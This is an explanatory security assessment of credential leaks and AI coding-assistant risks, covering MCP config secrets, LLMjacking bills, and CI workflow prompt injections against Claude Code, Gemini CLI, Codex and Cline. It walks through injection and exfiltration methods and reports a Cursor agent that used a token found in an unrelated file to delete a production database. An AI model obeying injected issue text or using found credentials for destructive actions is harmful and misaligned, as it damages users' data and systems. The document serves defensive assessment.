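Credentials can leak without an attacker when a developer commits a file that contains a key. MCP configuration has made this more common. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counts 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) worked when GitGuardian detected and tested them. The share that works today may be lower if owners have since revoked some of the keys. The 8.8% figure could also be too low, because GitGuardian cannot test many kinds of secret.

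The valid ones included keys for Google and for web-search services, and database addresses containing passwords. GitGuardian partly blames official setup guides, which often tell users to paste a key into the configuration file. When a team shares that file through the repository, it also shares the key.

Commits written with assistants can also leak secrets. In 2025, according to GitGuardian, 3.2% of public commits co-written by Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The 3.2% is doubtful because GitGuardian's monthly figures peak at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits (3.1%) in August, and a yearly average can't be higher than the highest month. From April the Claude Code commits were also about twice as long as others, so the leak rate per line may have been much the same. By December the Claude Code rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000 commits, about the same as for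 people working alone. These figures justify scanning every commit for secrets, whoever wrote it, but they don't show that assistants handle secrets less carefully than people.

Deleting a published key does not disable it, so anyone who copied it can use it until someone revokes it. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked. The figure covers only credentials that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022, although one heading in its report applies it to all secrets leaked that year.

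### Scope and lifetime

A credential's scope is what it permits, and its lifetime is how long it keeps working. The booking team counted eighteen credentials on its five laptops and one CI runner, not including browser sessions, which add at least one per developer. Suppose the team checks with each provider and finds the following.

| Credential | Scope | Lifetime | Systems it opens |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
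| AWS key on each laptop (5) | Administrator rights over the whole account | No expiry | Live website, customer database and backups |
| Model API key on each laptop (5) | The team's cloud workspace | No expiry | Shared files and API credit |
| GitHub token on each laptop (5) | Reading and changing every repository the developer can open | One year | The website's code and the developer's other private projects |
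| GitHub session in each browser (5) | Most of what the developer can do on the site | Two weeks | The developer's GitHub account |
| Runner's AWS key (1) | Publishing the website | No expiry | Live website |
| Runner's model API key (1) | The team's cloud workspace | No expiry | Shared files and API credit |
| Runner's GitHub token (1) | The website's repository | Until the job ends | The website's code |

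The team has as many AWS keys as GitHub tokens, but counting them is a poor way to judge the risk. Someone who steals a laptop's AWS key can copy the customer database today and use the key again next year. The runner's GitHub token gives access to one repository and may stop working within minutes, though an attacker already on the runner could use it during the job.

Having fewer keys might not help. If the five developers shared one AWS key, the team would have four fewer credentials, but malware on any laptop would still get administrator rights, and revoking the key would cut off all five developers. If each developer instead had two AWS keys that expired after eight hours, one for a test copy of the website and one for reading error logs, the team would have five more credentials than now. But a thief who took both keys from a laptop couldn't reach the customer database and would have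 at most eight hours to use them.

The s1ngularity attack shows how much a token's scope and lifetime matter. By Wiz's count, the attackers exposed about 14 private repositories per account. With a token limited to one repository, they could have exposed only one. Most of the thefts happened many hours before the attackers began exposing repositories on 28 August, so most tokens with an eight-hour lifetime would have expired by then.

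A short key lifetime helps much less if the malware stays on the machine, because it can steal each new key as it arrives. The same is true if the machine stores a login that can issue new keys, in which case the assessor should record the login's lifetime. The number of credentials also matters, because each extra copy is another that somebody could steal or publish.

The lifetime in the table should be the point at which the provider will reject the key, even if the team plans to replace it sooner. Teams often miss their planned replacement dates. Long-lived secrets overdue for replacement made up 60.4% of the problems that GitGuardian flagged in its customers' credentials.

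## Following the damage into cloud storage and bills

An attacker who steals a model API key from any of the booking team's six machines can get into the team's shared cloud workspace. The assessor therefore has to work out what the whole team could lose from one theft, including stored files and API credit.

### Shared files in Anthropic's workspaces

After capturing their own API key from Claude Code's traffic, Donenfeld and Vanunu asked what a thief could do with it. A thief could run up charges on the victim's account, but Anthropic's documentation led them to a more serious risk. Anthropic lets customers upload a document once and refer to it in later requests. The uploaded files belong to the workspace, not to the key that uploaded them, so every key for that workspace can work with all of them.

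The researchers created a workspace with two keys and uploaded a file. Anthropic's service marked the file as not downloadable, and their attempt to download it failed, but they obtained an identical copy through other features that the same key could use. They regard the restriction as a design choice and not a security boundary, since a developer who can upload a file usually has the original. That reasoning holds for the team's own developers but not for someone who steals a key and has never had the file.

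The restriction would be hard to turn into real protection, because customers store files for the model to read, and anyone who can ask the model about a contract can find out what it contains. An assessor should assume that someone with a key can read any file the key lets them show to the model.

A thief could also delete files and add new ones. According to Anthropic's *Files API*, nobody can change or rename a file after uploading it, so Check Point's claim that a thief could also modify files is only partly true. The thief would have to delete the file and upload a replacement, which gets a new identifier. An application that requests the old identifier would then get an error, which the team would probably notice. An application that selects the newest file with a familiar name would use the thief's version without any error.

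Suppose the booking team's workspace holds the refund rules that its assistant consults when editing the website. A thief with a key stolen from one laptop could replace these rules, and the site might soon promise refunds the company doesn't give. The replacement file could also contain a prompt injection, which would reach the other developers' assistants when they used the file.

Deletion may do more damage than replacement, because nobody can recover a deleted file. The team probably still has the originals of the files it uploaded, but reports, charts and other files that the model created may exist only in the workspace, so those are the ones to copy elsewhere.

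### What has changed since the test

Check Point published its test in February 2026, and Anthropic has since changed many of the rules around these files. The table compares Anthropic's documentation from November 2025 with the rules in late 2026, including changes from the *Claude Platform release notes*.

| | November 2025 | Late 2026 |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Keys that can reach a file | Any key for the workspace | Any key with access to the workspace |
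| Downloading an uploaded file | Refused | Refused |
| Recovering a deleted file | Impossible | Impossible |
| Storage | 100 GB per organisation | 1 TB per organisation |
| File requests | About 100 a minute | About 500 a minute |
| Lifetime of a file | Until somebody deletes it | The same, or an expiry of 1 hour to 90 days chosen at upload |
| Lifetime of a new key | No expiry setting | Optional expiry since July |
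| Addresses that can use a key | No allowlist | Optional allowlist, in beta since 5 November |

Check Point's main finding still holds. Uploaded files are accessible to the "entire workspace", as Anthropic now prominently warns. Anthropic advises customers to keep files that must stay separate in separate workspaces, so the workspace is the boundary to assess. If the booking team moved the runner's files to a second workspace, a key stolen from a laptop could no longer delete them, provided the laptop keys work only in the first.

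Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* presents the larger storage and the fivefold increase in the file request limit as improvements. They help customers with a lot of documents, but they also help a thief. At 500 requests a minute, a thief could delete 10,000 files in about 20 minutes, compared with 100 minutes under the old limit, which gives the team less time to notice.

The allowlist should help against a thief who copies a key and uses it elsewhere, because Anthropic refuses requests to the covered services from addresses not on the list. The allowlist would not stop malware that sends its requests from a developer's laptop.

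The reach of a key now also depends on its type. Anthropic's *Workspaces* describes several:

- A workspace key, which Anthropic calls a legacy type, works only in the workspace where somebody created it.
- A personal key acts as its user. It can be limited to one workspace, or it can work in every workspace that the user has access to.
- A service account key acts as an account for a program, with the same two options.
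- Claude Code creates a key for each user who signs in with an account for Anthropic's developer console. This key belongs to a separate Claude Code workspace.

A stolen Claude Code key may therefore give no access to the team's files if the team keeps them in another workspace. An unrestricted personal key could give a thief access to all of them and, if it has an administrator's permissions, could also let the thief manage workspaces and the organisation's members. The assessor should ask which type of key is on each laptop, because "a model API key" in an inventory could mean any of these.

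Members with Anthropic's "Limited Developer" role cannot download or delete files on the console's file page, but this restriction does not apply to the API. Someone who stole such a member's API key could still delete files, so an assessor who looks only at the console would underestimate the risk.

Anthropic can also keep a record of file uploads, downloads and deletions, but only for organisations that have turned on its Compliance API. Nobody can reconstruct the record for a period when the API was off. The record also leaves out requests that list the files. Asking the model about a file doesn't count as a download, so a record with no suspicious downloads doesn't prove that nobody read the files.

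### Keys to a general cloud account

A key for a general cloud service such as AWS gives whatever access its permissions allow, and an administrator can set these by action and by resource. They can range from only reading error logs to deleting every database in the account. The AWS key on each of the booking team's laptops has administrator rights, so a thief could use any of them to get the team's customer data and backups. The runner's key doesn't give direct access to either.

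The team can choose which workspace an Anthropic workspace key gives access to, but the key can then access every file in that workspace. The AWS key can do far more damage at worst, but the team can restrict it more precisely, for instance by letting it read customer records without deleting them.

A stolen key may be more dangerous than its listed permissions suggest, because some permissions let a thief obtain others. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes attackers who went from a developer's local environment to full administrative control of a cloud account in less than 72 hours. They abused the trust between the cloud platform and a service that builds and releases software. For each key, the assessor should ask whether a thief could use it to create new keys, change permissions or start something that runs with greater rights.

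Cloud services offer several protections against deletion. People tend to group them together as "backups", although they deal with different problems.

| Protection | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Versioning: the service keeps the old copy when somebody overwrites or deletes a file | Permanent loss through an ordinary deletion or overwrite | Loss through a key that can also delete the old copies |
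| Deletion lock: the service refuses to delete a copy before a set date | Early deletion, even by an administrator if the lock is of the strictest kind | Loss of data that the lock doesn't cover |
| Separate backup: a copy in another account, under other credentials | Loss of everything in the first account | Loss of changes since the last backup, or theft of both sets of credentials |

If someone stole an AWS key from a laptop, versioning would do little for the booking team, because an administrator can delete the old versions too. The team's current backups have the same weakness because they are in the account that the key opens. A backup in a second account would survive, as long as no laptop also holds a key to that account.

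None of these protections stops a thief from reading data. Each extra copy is another place to steal it from, so a backup needs access rules at least as strict as the original's.

### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025 an attacker tried to make Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant, delete users' local files and cloud resources. The instruction to do so shipped in one version of the assistant's Visual Studio Code extension, which AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) identifies as 1.84.0. A GitHub token with too broad a scope had let the attacker add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code.

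AWS found that the malicious code had reached users but could not run because of a syntax error, so it changed nothing in customers' environments. AWS withdrew version 1.84.0, replaced the credentials and released 1.85.0. The attacker had contacted the news outlet 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater", according to BeyondMachines' *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised*. It is unclear whether the error was intentional, though a deliberately broken attack would be consistent with a wish to embarrass Amazon.

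AWS has an interest in reporting that no customer suffered harm, but its explanation is specific and admits the unflattering fact that the code reached customers. An assessor can reasonably record the incident as a release compromise with no known damage.

A mistake in the attacker's code prevented the harm, so the product's defences deserve no credit for it. If the code had worked, the result would have depended on whether the model followed the instruction and on what the user's AWS credentials allowed. A user with a read-only key would have kept their cloud resources, but a developer on the booking team with administrator rights could have lost the website and its backups.

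AWS asks users to remove any remaining copies of 1.84.0, including those in derived products, even though a syntax error prevents the code from running. This is sensible advice, since someone maintaining a derived version might fix the error without realising what the code does.

### A deletion with no attacker

An assistant can do similar damage by mistake. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database this way in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the company used Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6 and kept its data with the hosting provider Railway.

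The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using a token it had found in an unrelated file. The company had created that token to add and remove web domains, but the token could also delete production storage. The volume contained the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

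TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the backups were lost too because, according to Crane, Railway kept them on the same volume as the data, and its API deleted both in response to one call without asking for confirmation. Crane blames this arrangement more than the model.

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But the data was eventually recovered, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, which also advises caution about details that come from the chatbot's own account of its actions.

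That caution applies mainly to the agent's motives. Its "confession" is weak evidence of why it deleted the data, because a model's explanation of a past action is plausible text that may not match what caused the action. The accidental deletion of cloud data is much better supported, since Crane reported it against the company's interest and the outage affected its customers.

The token's permissions matter more to an assessor than the reason it was used, because a thief who found it in the same file could have deleted the same volume. A token that worked only for web domains would have prevented the loss in either case, as would one limited to staging if the volume belonged to production. Separate backups would not have prevented the outage, but they would have let the company restore its data without depending on the provider.

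The booking team's inventory should therefore cover accidents too. For each key the assistant can read, the team should ask what would happen if the assistant used it for the most destructive action the key permits.

### Spending the victim's credit

A thief with no interest in the team's data can still use its model API key to run large language models (LLMs) at the team's expense, or sell that access to others. People in the security industry call this LLMjacking.

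Many of the detailed cases involve Google's Gemini models, and several come from the victims. The amounts reported are what the provider charged, which could be more than the victim eventually paid. In TokenLedger's *I lost $48,000 to a leaked API key* (2026), the company's founder describes a Google key that ended up in a public GitHub repository in October 2025. The founder noticed the charges about 48 hours later, when opening the billing page for another reason. Google credits worth $25,000 covered part of the charges. The founder now sells a billing tool, so the company has a reason to publicise the story.

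Three developers in Mexico had an even larger bill in February 2026. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* reports that their startup was charged $82,314 over two days, compared with its normal spending of about $180 a month on Google services.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that a thief used a key stolen from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000. METR lost no money directly because the model's developer had supplied the credits free of charge, so the case is better evidence of how much a thief can consume than of what a customer would have to pay.

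Bills can be even higher. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) cites Google's threat intelligence group, which found that some victims were fraudulently charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and that some lost $1 million in total before the access ended. *AI Token Jacking* (Smith) describes another case of nearly $1 million, from the security research group Unit 42.

Dividing each amount by its duration gives an average hourly spend, which is more useful for planning than the total.

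| Case | Amount | Duration | Average per hour |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Forum user, late 2025 | $6,909 | About a month | About $10 |
| TokenLedger's founder, October 2025 | $48,000 | About 48 hours | About $1,000 |
| METR, 2026 | $600,000 in free credits | Three weeks | About $1,200 |
| Startup in Mexico, February 2026 | $82,314 | Two days | About $1,700 |
| Worst daily charges in Google's finding | More than $100,000 | One day | More than $4,100 |

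A rate limit can reduce the charges a thief runs up. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the forum user reports over a billion requests, of which Google refused 99% because they exceeded the limit. The user was charged only for the remaining 1%. Google's support staff told the user that such charges generally count as "valid usage" unless an error by Google caused them, so a team can't assume that the provider will cancel them.

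A rate limit can also block the victim, because once the thief uses up the requests or tokens allowed each minute, the provider refuses the team's own requests too. In the booking team's case, a key stolen from a laptop might stop the assistant on the CI runner from reviewing changes. The developers would see rate-limit errors and might at first ask for a higher limit, which would let the thief run up a larger bill.

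### Reselling stolen access

Thieves can use so much because they resell access. A service with many customers can use a stolen key day and night, which is more than one person could do by typing questions. David describes a service called Jet Night that sells unlimited access for about $60 a month, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys. According to Smith, thieves feed stolen keys into resale services within minutes of getting them.

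*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), a study for the security company Pillar Security, describes another marketplace, which sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. The researchers set up decoy servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. The attackers targeted model servers and MCP servers that owners had left open to the internet, often without a password. The sessions are evidence of demand for hijacked access, but they don't show how many keys were stolen.

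Demand for AI accounts seems to be growing. Techzine reports that Google found their average market price doubled in 2026. Higher prices give thieves more reason to search a developer's machine for model keys, which they might once have ignored in favour of passwords and cryptocurrency.

The buyers may cause the victim a further problem. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that stolen keys power an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums. To the model provider, those attacks appear to come from the key's owner. Anthropic's release notes for October 2026 imply that a safety enforcement action can apply to a customer's whole organisation, so the booking team might lose its access because of what a stranger did with its key.

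Some providers intervene before the victim does. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* notes that some AI companies detect this abuse, sign the affected users out and remove their payment cards. This limits the bill, but the team must restore its access before it can work again.

Attackers can also steal computing power with keys for other services. SiliconANGLE reports that in April 2026 an attacker used an exposed GitHub token to start machines with expensive graphics processors, billed to the victim. An attacker could do the same in AWS with the administrator keys on the booking team's laptops, so a spending limit on the model API alone would leave the larger AWS account unprotected.

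### The largest loss before somebody revokes the key

An assessor can estimate the largest possible bill from the spending cap, the highest hourly spend and the number of hours until the key stops working.

Largest loss = the lower of the spending cap and (hourly spend × hours)

Rate limits and prices determine how much a thief can spend in an hour. Suppose the booking team's workspace allows 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute for each model. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so a thief who used the full limits would spend $2 on input and $2 on output each minute, or $240 an hour. Claude Fable 5.2 costs twice as much, so the same usage would cost $480 an hour. Using both models at once would cost $720 an hour.

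| Time until the key stops working | Loss without a cap | Loss with a monthly cap of $2,000 |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 1 hour | $720 | $720 |
| 10 hours | $7,200 | $2,000 |
| 48 hours | $34,560 | $2,000 |
| 3 weeks | $362,880 | $2,000, or $4,000 if a new month begins |

With the cap, the loss stops growing after about 2 hours and 47 minutes. The cap makes no difference if the team finds the theft within an hour, but it prevents almost all of the loss if the theft continues over a weekend.

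An assessor can easily underestimate the loss. Anthropic sets limits for each model, so the assessor has to add up the limits for all the models that the key can use. Faster modes may have separate limits and higher prices. The spending cap also depends on which workspace the stolen key gives access to. Someone with a key that works in several workspaces could use up the cap in each, until total spending reaches the organisation's own limit.

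The hours run from the theft until the provider rejects the key, including any delay before the charges become visible. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, another thread on Google's forum, the family of a Brazilian tyre shop owner reports a bill of about $14,000 in June 2026 and billing data that took ten hours to appear. At $720 an hour, a ten-hour delay would cost the booking team $7,200 before anyone could see the first charge.

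Revoking a key quickly after an alert may not be enough. TechRadar's *USD15k bill destroyed a solo developer's startup* describes a developer who revoked a key within minutes of a billing alert, but the charges had already reached $15,400. An alert does not stop further charges, and a cap that relied on equally late billing data could also let the bill exceed it. The assessor should ask the provider whether it refuses further requests at the cap and how current its billing data is.

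TechRadar also mentions a Japanese company that had about $128,000 in unauthorised charges despite restricting IP addresses at its firewall. The firewall probably didn't help because it controls only traffic to and from the company's own network, and a thief with a copied key contacts the model provider directly. Only a restriction that the provider enforces, like Anthropic's new allowlist, could block those requests.

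The Brazilian case also involved a hidden change, in which the family's Google Maps key gained access to Gemini without any warning to them. Companies often put Maps keys in public web pages, where anyone can copy them. An old key that looked harmless in last year's inventory may now be usable to run up charges for models, so the assessor should check the key's current permissions rather than rely on its original purpose.

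A cap can itself cause an interruption. If the booking team has already spent $1,200 of its $2,000 this month, the thief can spend only the remaining $800, but the developers then can't use their assistant until they raise the cap or a new month begins. For a website company, that is usually better than a large bill. A business that answers customers through the same workspace might lose more money from the interruption than from the bill.

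### The time needed to fill the storage

A thief could also fill the storage so that the team can't upload anything. Check Point lists this as one use of a stolen key and gives the quota as 100 GB. At 100 megabits a second, the calculation is as follows:

100 GB = 800,000 megabits

800,000 megabits ÷ 100 megabits a second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes

Filling Anthropic's current quota of 1 TB would take ten times as long at the same speed, or about 22 hours and 13 minutes, which gives the team nearly a day to notice. But the thief can rent a server with a faster connection, and at 1,000 megabits a second the larger quota would again fill in only 2 hours and 13 minutes. Files already in storage shorten the time further. The limit on file requests wouldn't prevent this, because 2,000 files of the maximum size, 500 MB, fill the terabyte.

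All workspaces in an organisation share one storage quota. Anthropic's documentation from November 2025 already described it as a limit "per organization", although Check Point calls it the workspace's storage. Someone with a stolen key to only the booking team's workspace could therefore fill the quota and block uploads for every other team in the company. Separate workspaces protect files from being read or deleted, but they don't reserve storage for each team. According to OpenAI's *File storage quota errors for API users*, each OpenAI project has its own 2.5 TB quota, so filling one project would not use up another's quota.

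When the quota is full, new uploads fail until somebody deletes files, according to Anthropic's *Files*. Anthropic doesn't charge for uploads or other file operations, so the company loses working time but its bill doesn't grow. A thief gains little from filling the quota, so this is less likely than resale, but it might appeal to somebody who wants to disrupt the company.

A developer cleaning up in a hurry might permanently delete everything uploaded that day, including a colleague's work. The team should first revoke the stolen key so that the thief can't upload more files, and then work out which files to delete by comparing upload times and file names with those of the files its own programs created.

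## Checking automated build and release workflows

The booking team's CI runner tests proposed changes, has an assistant review them and publishes new versions of the website. Someone who steals a key from a laptop can run up the team's bill or delete its files. In workflow manipulation, an outsider who controls the runner can also change what the team publishes, and so reach the website's users.

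### How a runner differs from a laptop

On GitHub, a workflow is a file in the repository that lists jobs and the events that start them, commonly a new issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change). Workflows used to carry out only fixed steps, such as running tests. Microsoft (2026) explains that a workflow with an assistant also puts the text of the issue or pull request into a prompt and acts on the model's reply. The workflow runs on a machine that may hold a GitHub token, cloud credentials and keys for publishing packages.

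A stranger can start an assistant on a workflow runner by opening an issue, whenever and as often as they like, whereas on a laptop the developer decides when to ask the assistant about a bug report. Nobody is there to answer an approval prompt on the runner, so whoever writes the workflow has to approve tools in advance. In a public repository, the workflow file is public too, so an attacker can look up the assistant's tools and the names of its secrets before writing the issue.

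Aikido described this pattern as practical and "already present in real workflows", and Microsoft has since seen people try it in public repositories. One attacker hid instructions in a part of an issue that GitHub doesn't display but the model reads. Another disguised instructions as a feature request, and the assistant prepared a change to a documentation site that would have sent visitors' session tokens to the attacker. A maintainer would still have had to accept the change, and the repository was only a copy of the real project, which Microsoft thinks the attacker was using for practice.

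### Who can start the assistant

Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action is a ready-made component that runs Claude Code in a workflow. By default, it starts only for people who are allowed to change the repository's code. RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, reports that this check let through every GitHub App, a kind of automated account, on the assumption that an administrator had installed the app. But anyone can create an app and use it to open issues in public repositories where it isn't installed.

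Anthropic fixed the flaw in January 2026, four days after it was reported. Until then, the flaw exposed the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached the projects that use it.

Attackers didn't need a flaw to start the assistant in some workflows, because the developers had turned on a setting that lets anyone start it. Anthropic's documentation called the setting risky and advised using it only with very limited permissions, for example to label issues. Anthropic's example of such a workflow used the setting, and many projects copied the example.

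RyotaK showed that permission to edit issues can give an outsider a way to change code. An outsider could get the labelling workflow to reveal its GitHub token, then wait for a trusted team member to ask Claude to deal with an issue. If the outsider used the token to rewrite that issue before Claude read it, a second workflow, which could obtain permission to change code, would follow the new text as if the team member had written it. Each workflow looked acceptable on its own, so an assessor has to check what one workflow can change that another will later read.

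Anthropic's action now ignores issues and comments edited after the workflow starts. RyotaK, who has reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system, still advises against letting everyone use the action.

### Flaws in the vendors' own workflows

In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat security conference. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Meged found them in the vendors' own repositories, which used the default configurations. An attack could start from a single GitHub issue.

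Anthropic needed three rounds of fixes for Claude Code. The action approved certain Git commands in advance and checked each for suspicious characters, but the check didn't cover a Git option that specifies a program to run. In the first attack, a harmless-looking command could use that option to run an outsider's code and expose every secret in the workflow.

Anthropic then removed most shell commands. Meged found that some of the commands Claude Code ran without asking were not confined to the project folder. An outsider could use them to read any file on the runner, including one that holds the program's environment variables. Anthropic first replied that the folder limit was never meant as a security barrier, and later closed off the public report through which the secrets could leak.

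The third attack extracted secrets through Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages, which contacts about 98 approved sites without a permission prompt. Even a site that is safe to read from can be used to leak data. Hugging Face, one of the approved sites, publishes download counts, and an outsider could choose which pages the assistant fetched so that these counts revealed a secret one character at a time.

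Microsoft found a related gap in Claude Code. On runners open to strangers, Claude Code withheld credentials from shell commands, but its file-reading tool runs inside the main program, which holds the model API key, so the tool could still read the key. In Microsoft's test, the model then returned the key in a slightly altered form that GitHub's secret scanner didn't detect. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files in version 2.1.128 on 5 May 2026.

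Google's workflow ran Gemini CLI on every new issue and approved all its tool calls. To protect its secrets, the workflow started the assistant in a second process without them, but that process could still read the first one's environment variables from memory. The list of permitted commands didn't help because Gemini CLI checked it only when loading tools, not when running them. A stranger could obtain the runner's secrets and gain write access to a repository with more than 100,000 GitHub stars.

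OpenAI's workflow looked more careful but was still vulnerable because its two Codex sessions shared a folder. The first session read the stranger's issue and classified it, an ordinary program checked the classification, and the second session used a GitHub token to apply the label. The first session could write the stranger's instructions to AGENTS.md, a file that Codex loads as instructions, and the second would then follow them with access to the token.

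Codex loads AGENTS.md by design, because teams use the file to tell it how to work on their project. The mistake was letting a session that had read text from an untrusted source write the file for a session with more privileges. OpenAI's fix therefore kept the feature but gave each session its own copy of the project, made the sandbox read-only and protected the file against changes.

| Assistant | What the workflow wrongly relied on | What an outsider could obtain | Response |
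| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Claude Code | Commands and websites labelled as safe | All workflow secrets, including the model API key and GitHub token | Three rounds of fixes over about three months |
| Gemini CLI | A second process without the secrets, and a list of permitted commands | The runner's secrets and write access to the repository | New trust rules for Gemini CLI |
| Codex | A check on the first session's answer, but not on the files it left | Control of a session that held a GitHub token | Separate jobs, a read-only sandbox and a protected AGENTS.md |

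Google gave the Gemini CLI flaw a CVE number, CVE-2026-12537, and the highest possible severity score, 10.0. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) credits Meged and Devansh Batham. The record describes how a hostile settings file in a project can run code on the machine before the sandbox starts, whereas Meged's attack used issue text. The advisory behind the record, OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), also covers the list of permitted commands, so an assessor who reads only the CVE description could check pull requests for hostile files and overlook issues.

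The flaw affects Gemini CLI before 0.39.1 and Google's GitHub action before 0.1.22. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists a preview of version 0.40.0 as affected, so a higher version number doesn't guarantee the fix. INCIBE shows a second score of 7.8 under an older version of the scoring system, but the advisory's score is 10.0 under that version too. When the CVE record came out on 24 June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had marked exploitation as "none".

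The advisory dates from 24 April, so a scanner that looks only for CVE numbers would have missed the flaw for two months. Other flaws never get a CVE number. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that a researcher named Guan found ways to attack the GitHub integrations of Claude, Gemini and Copilot. Anthropic rated the flaw in its integration 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100. None of the three vendors assigned a CVE or published an advisory, so teams that had pinned their workflows to an old version had no warning. An assessor can't treat an empty list of CVEs as evidence that an action is safe.

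### When the trust dialog never appears

The settings-file route worked in Gemini CLI because, on a runner, the tool "automatically trusted workspace folders" and loaded their configuration and environment variables, according to the advisory quoted by The Hacker News (2026). Updating Gemini CLI removes this behaviour, but Claude Code behaves similarly, and Anthropic considers that intended.

The CI variant of TrustFall doesn't need a developer to accept the trust dialog, as the laptop version does. Adversa AI found that Anthropic's action starts Claude Code on the runner without a terminal, so the dialog can't appear. The action also enables all of a project's MCP servers. An attacker therefore only needs a pull request that adds a hostile server to the project's MCP file, without the setting that approves the server on a laptop.

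Adversa AI tried this on one of its own repositories, using a planted secret. The secret reached the company's collection server seconds after the workflow started.

Anthropic's argument that accepting the dialog means consenting to the whole project configuration doesn't apply on a runner, where no user has accepted anything. The team wrote the workflow before it had seen the stranger's pull request, which weakens any reply Anthropic could make that writing the workflow was consent. Google treated automatic trust on runners as a critical flaw, which also counts against Anthropic's position, although the hostile file could do different things in the two cases.

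By default, Anthropic's action limits who can start it, which makes the attack harder for a stranger. The attack would need either a workflow that is open to everyone or a team member who asks Claude to look at the stranger's pull request. The second is quite likely, because reviewing other people's changes is a common reason to install the action. The assessor should also check whether GitHub passes the secrets to a run started by a stranger's pull request, which depends on the event that triggers the workflow.

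Adversa AI advises teams to run Claude Code on runners only for code that somebody has already reviewed. A team that wants the assistant's help with the review can't follow this advice. The company also suggests keeping deployment keys and cloud credentials off that runner and blocking any pull request that changes the MCP file until a person has read it, and such a team can still do both.

### From an issue title to a published package

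In SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis*, Alex Polyakov of Adversa AI calls the developers of widely used tools "a realistic prime target", because an outsider who alters such a tool reaches everyone who installs it. Three months before TrustFall, an outsider altered Cline, an open-source coding assistant with more than 5 million installs.

Cline's developers had added a workflow on 21 December 2025 that used Claude to sort incoming issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it, and Claude could run shell commands. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explains how an outsider could get from there to Cline's releases:

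1. The outsider opens an issue with a request to the assistant in its title, which the workflow copies into the prompt.
2. Claude follows the request and runs the outsider's code on the runner. In Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, this worked every time.
3. The code replaces files in a cache, a store that workflows use to avoid downloading the same material again. All workflows on the main branch share it.
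4. Cline's nightly release workflow loads the altered files and runs them. This workflow holds the tokens for publishing Cline.
5. The outsider copies the tokens and publishes a package under Cline's name.

The sorting workflow could edit issues but not change code, and the only secret it could reach directly was the model API key. The cache connected it to a workflow that could publish, but an assessor who looked only at the sorting workflow's permissions would probably have rated it a modest risk.

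Cline's nightly tokens could also publish its ordinary releases. The two extension marketplaces tie a token to the publisher, and npm ties it to the package. Cline used the same publisher and package for both kinds of release.

Khan reported the flaw privately to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. After Khan published it on 9 February, Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. Cline admitted in its *Post-mortem* (2026) that someone deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The company had checked its work on a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that stolen npm credentials still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens.

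On 17 February somebody used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. The company's editor extensions were not affected.

The public evidence proves only the last step of the sequence, that an outsider used the exposed token. The evidence for the earlier steps is good but indirect. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, but calls the issue workflow only the most obvious way in. Cline explains what an attacker could have done but doesn't identify the issue that did it.

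### What reached developers' machines

The altered package differed from the previous release in its version number and one added instruction, which ran during installation and installed OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files for its user. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads before Cline withdrew the version.

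Another figure, 418,545, sometimes appears beside this one. It comes from Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, and is the number of downloads of all versions in the 30 days up to the attack. The two figures fit together:

418,545 ÷ 30 days ÷ 3 = about 4,650 downloads in an average eight hours

So the altered version was downloaded at about the package's normal rate. Fewer than 4,000 machines may have been affected, since one CI runner can download the same package many times.

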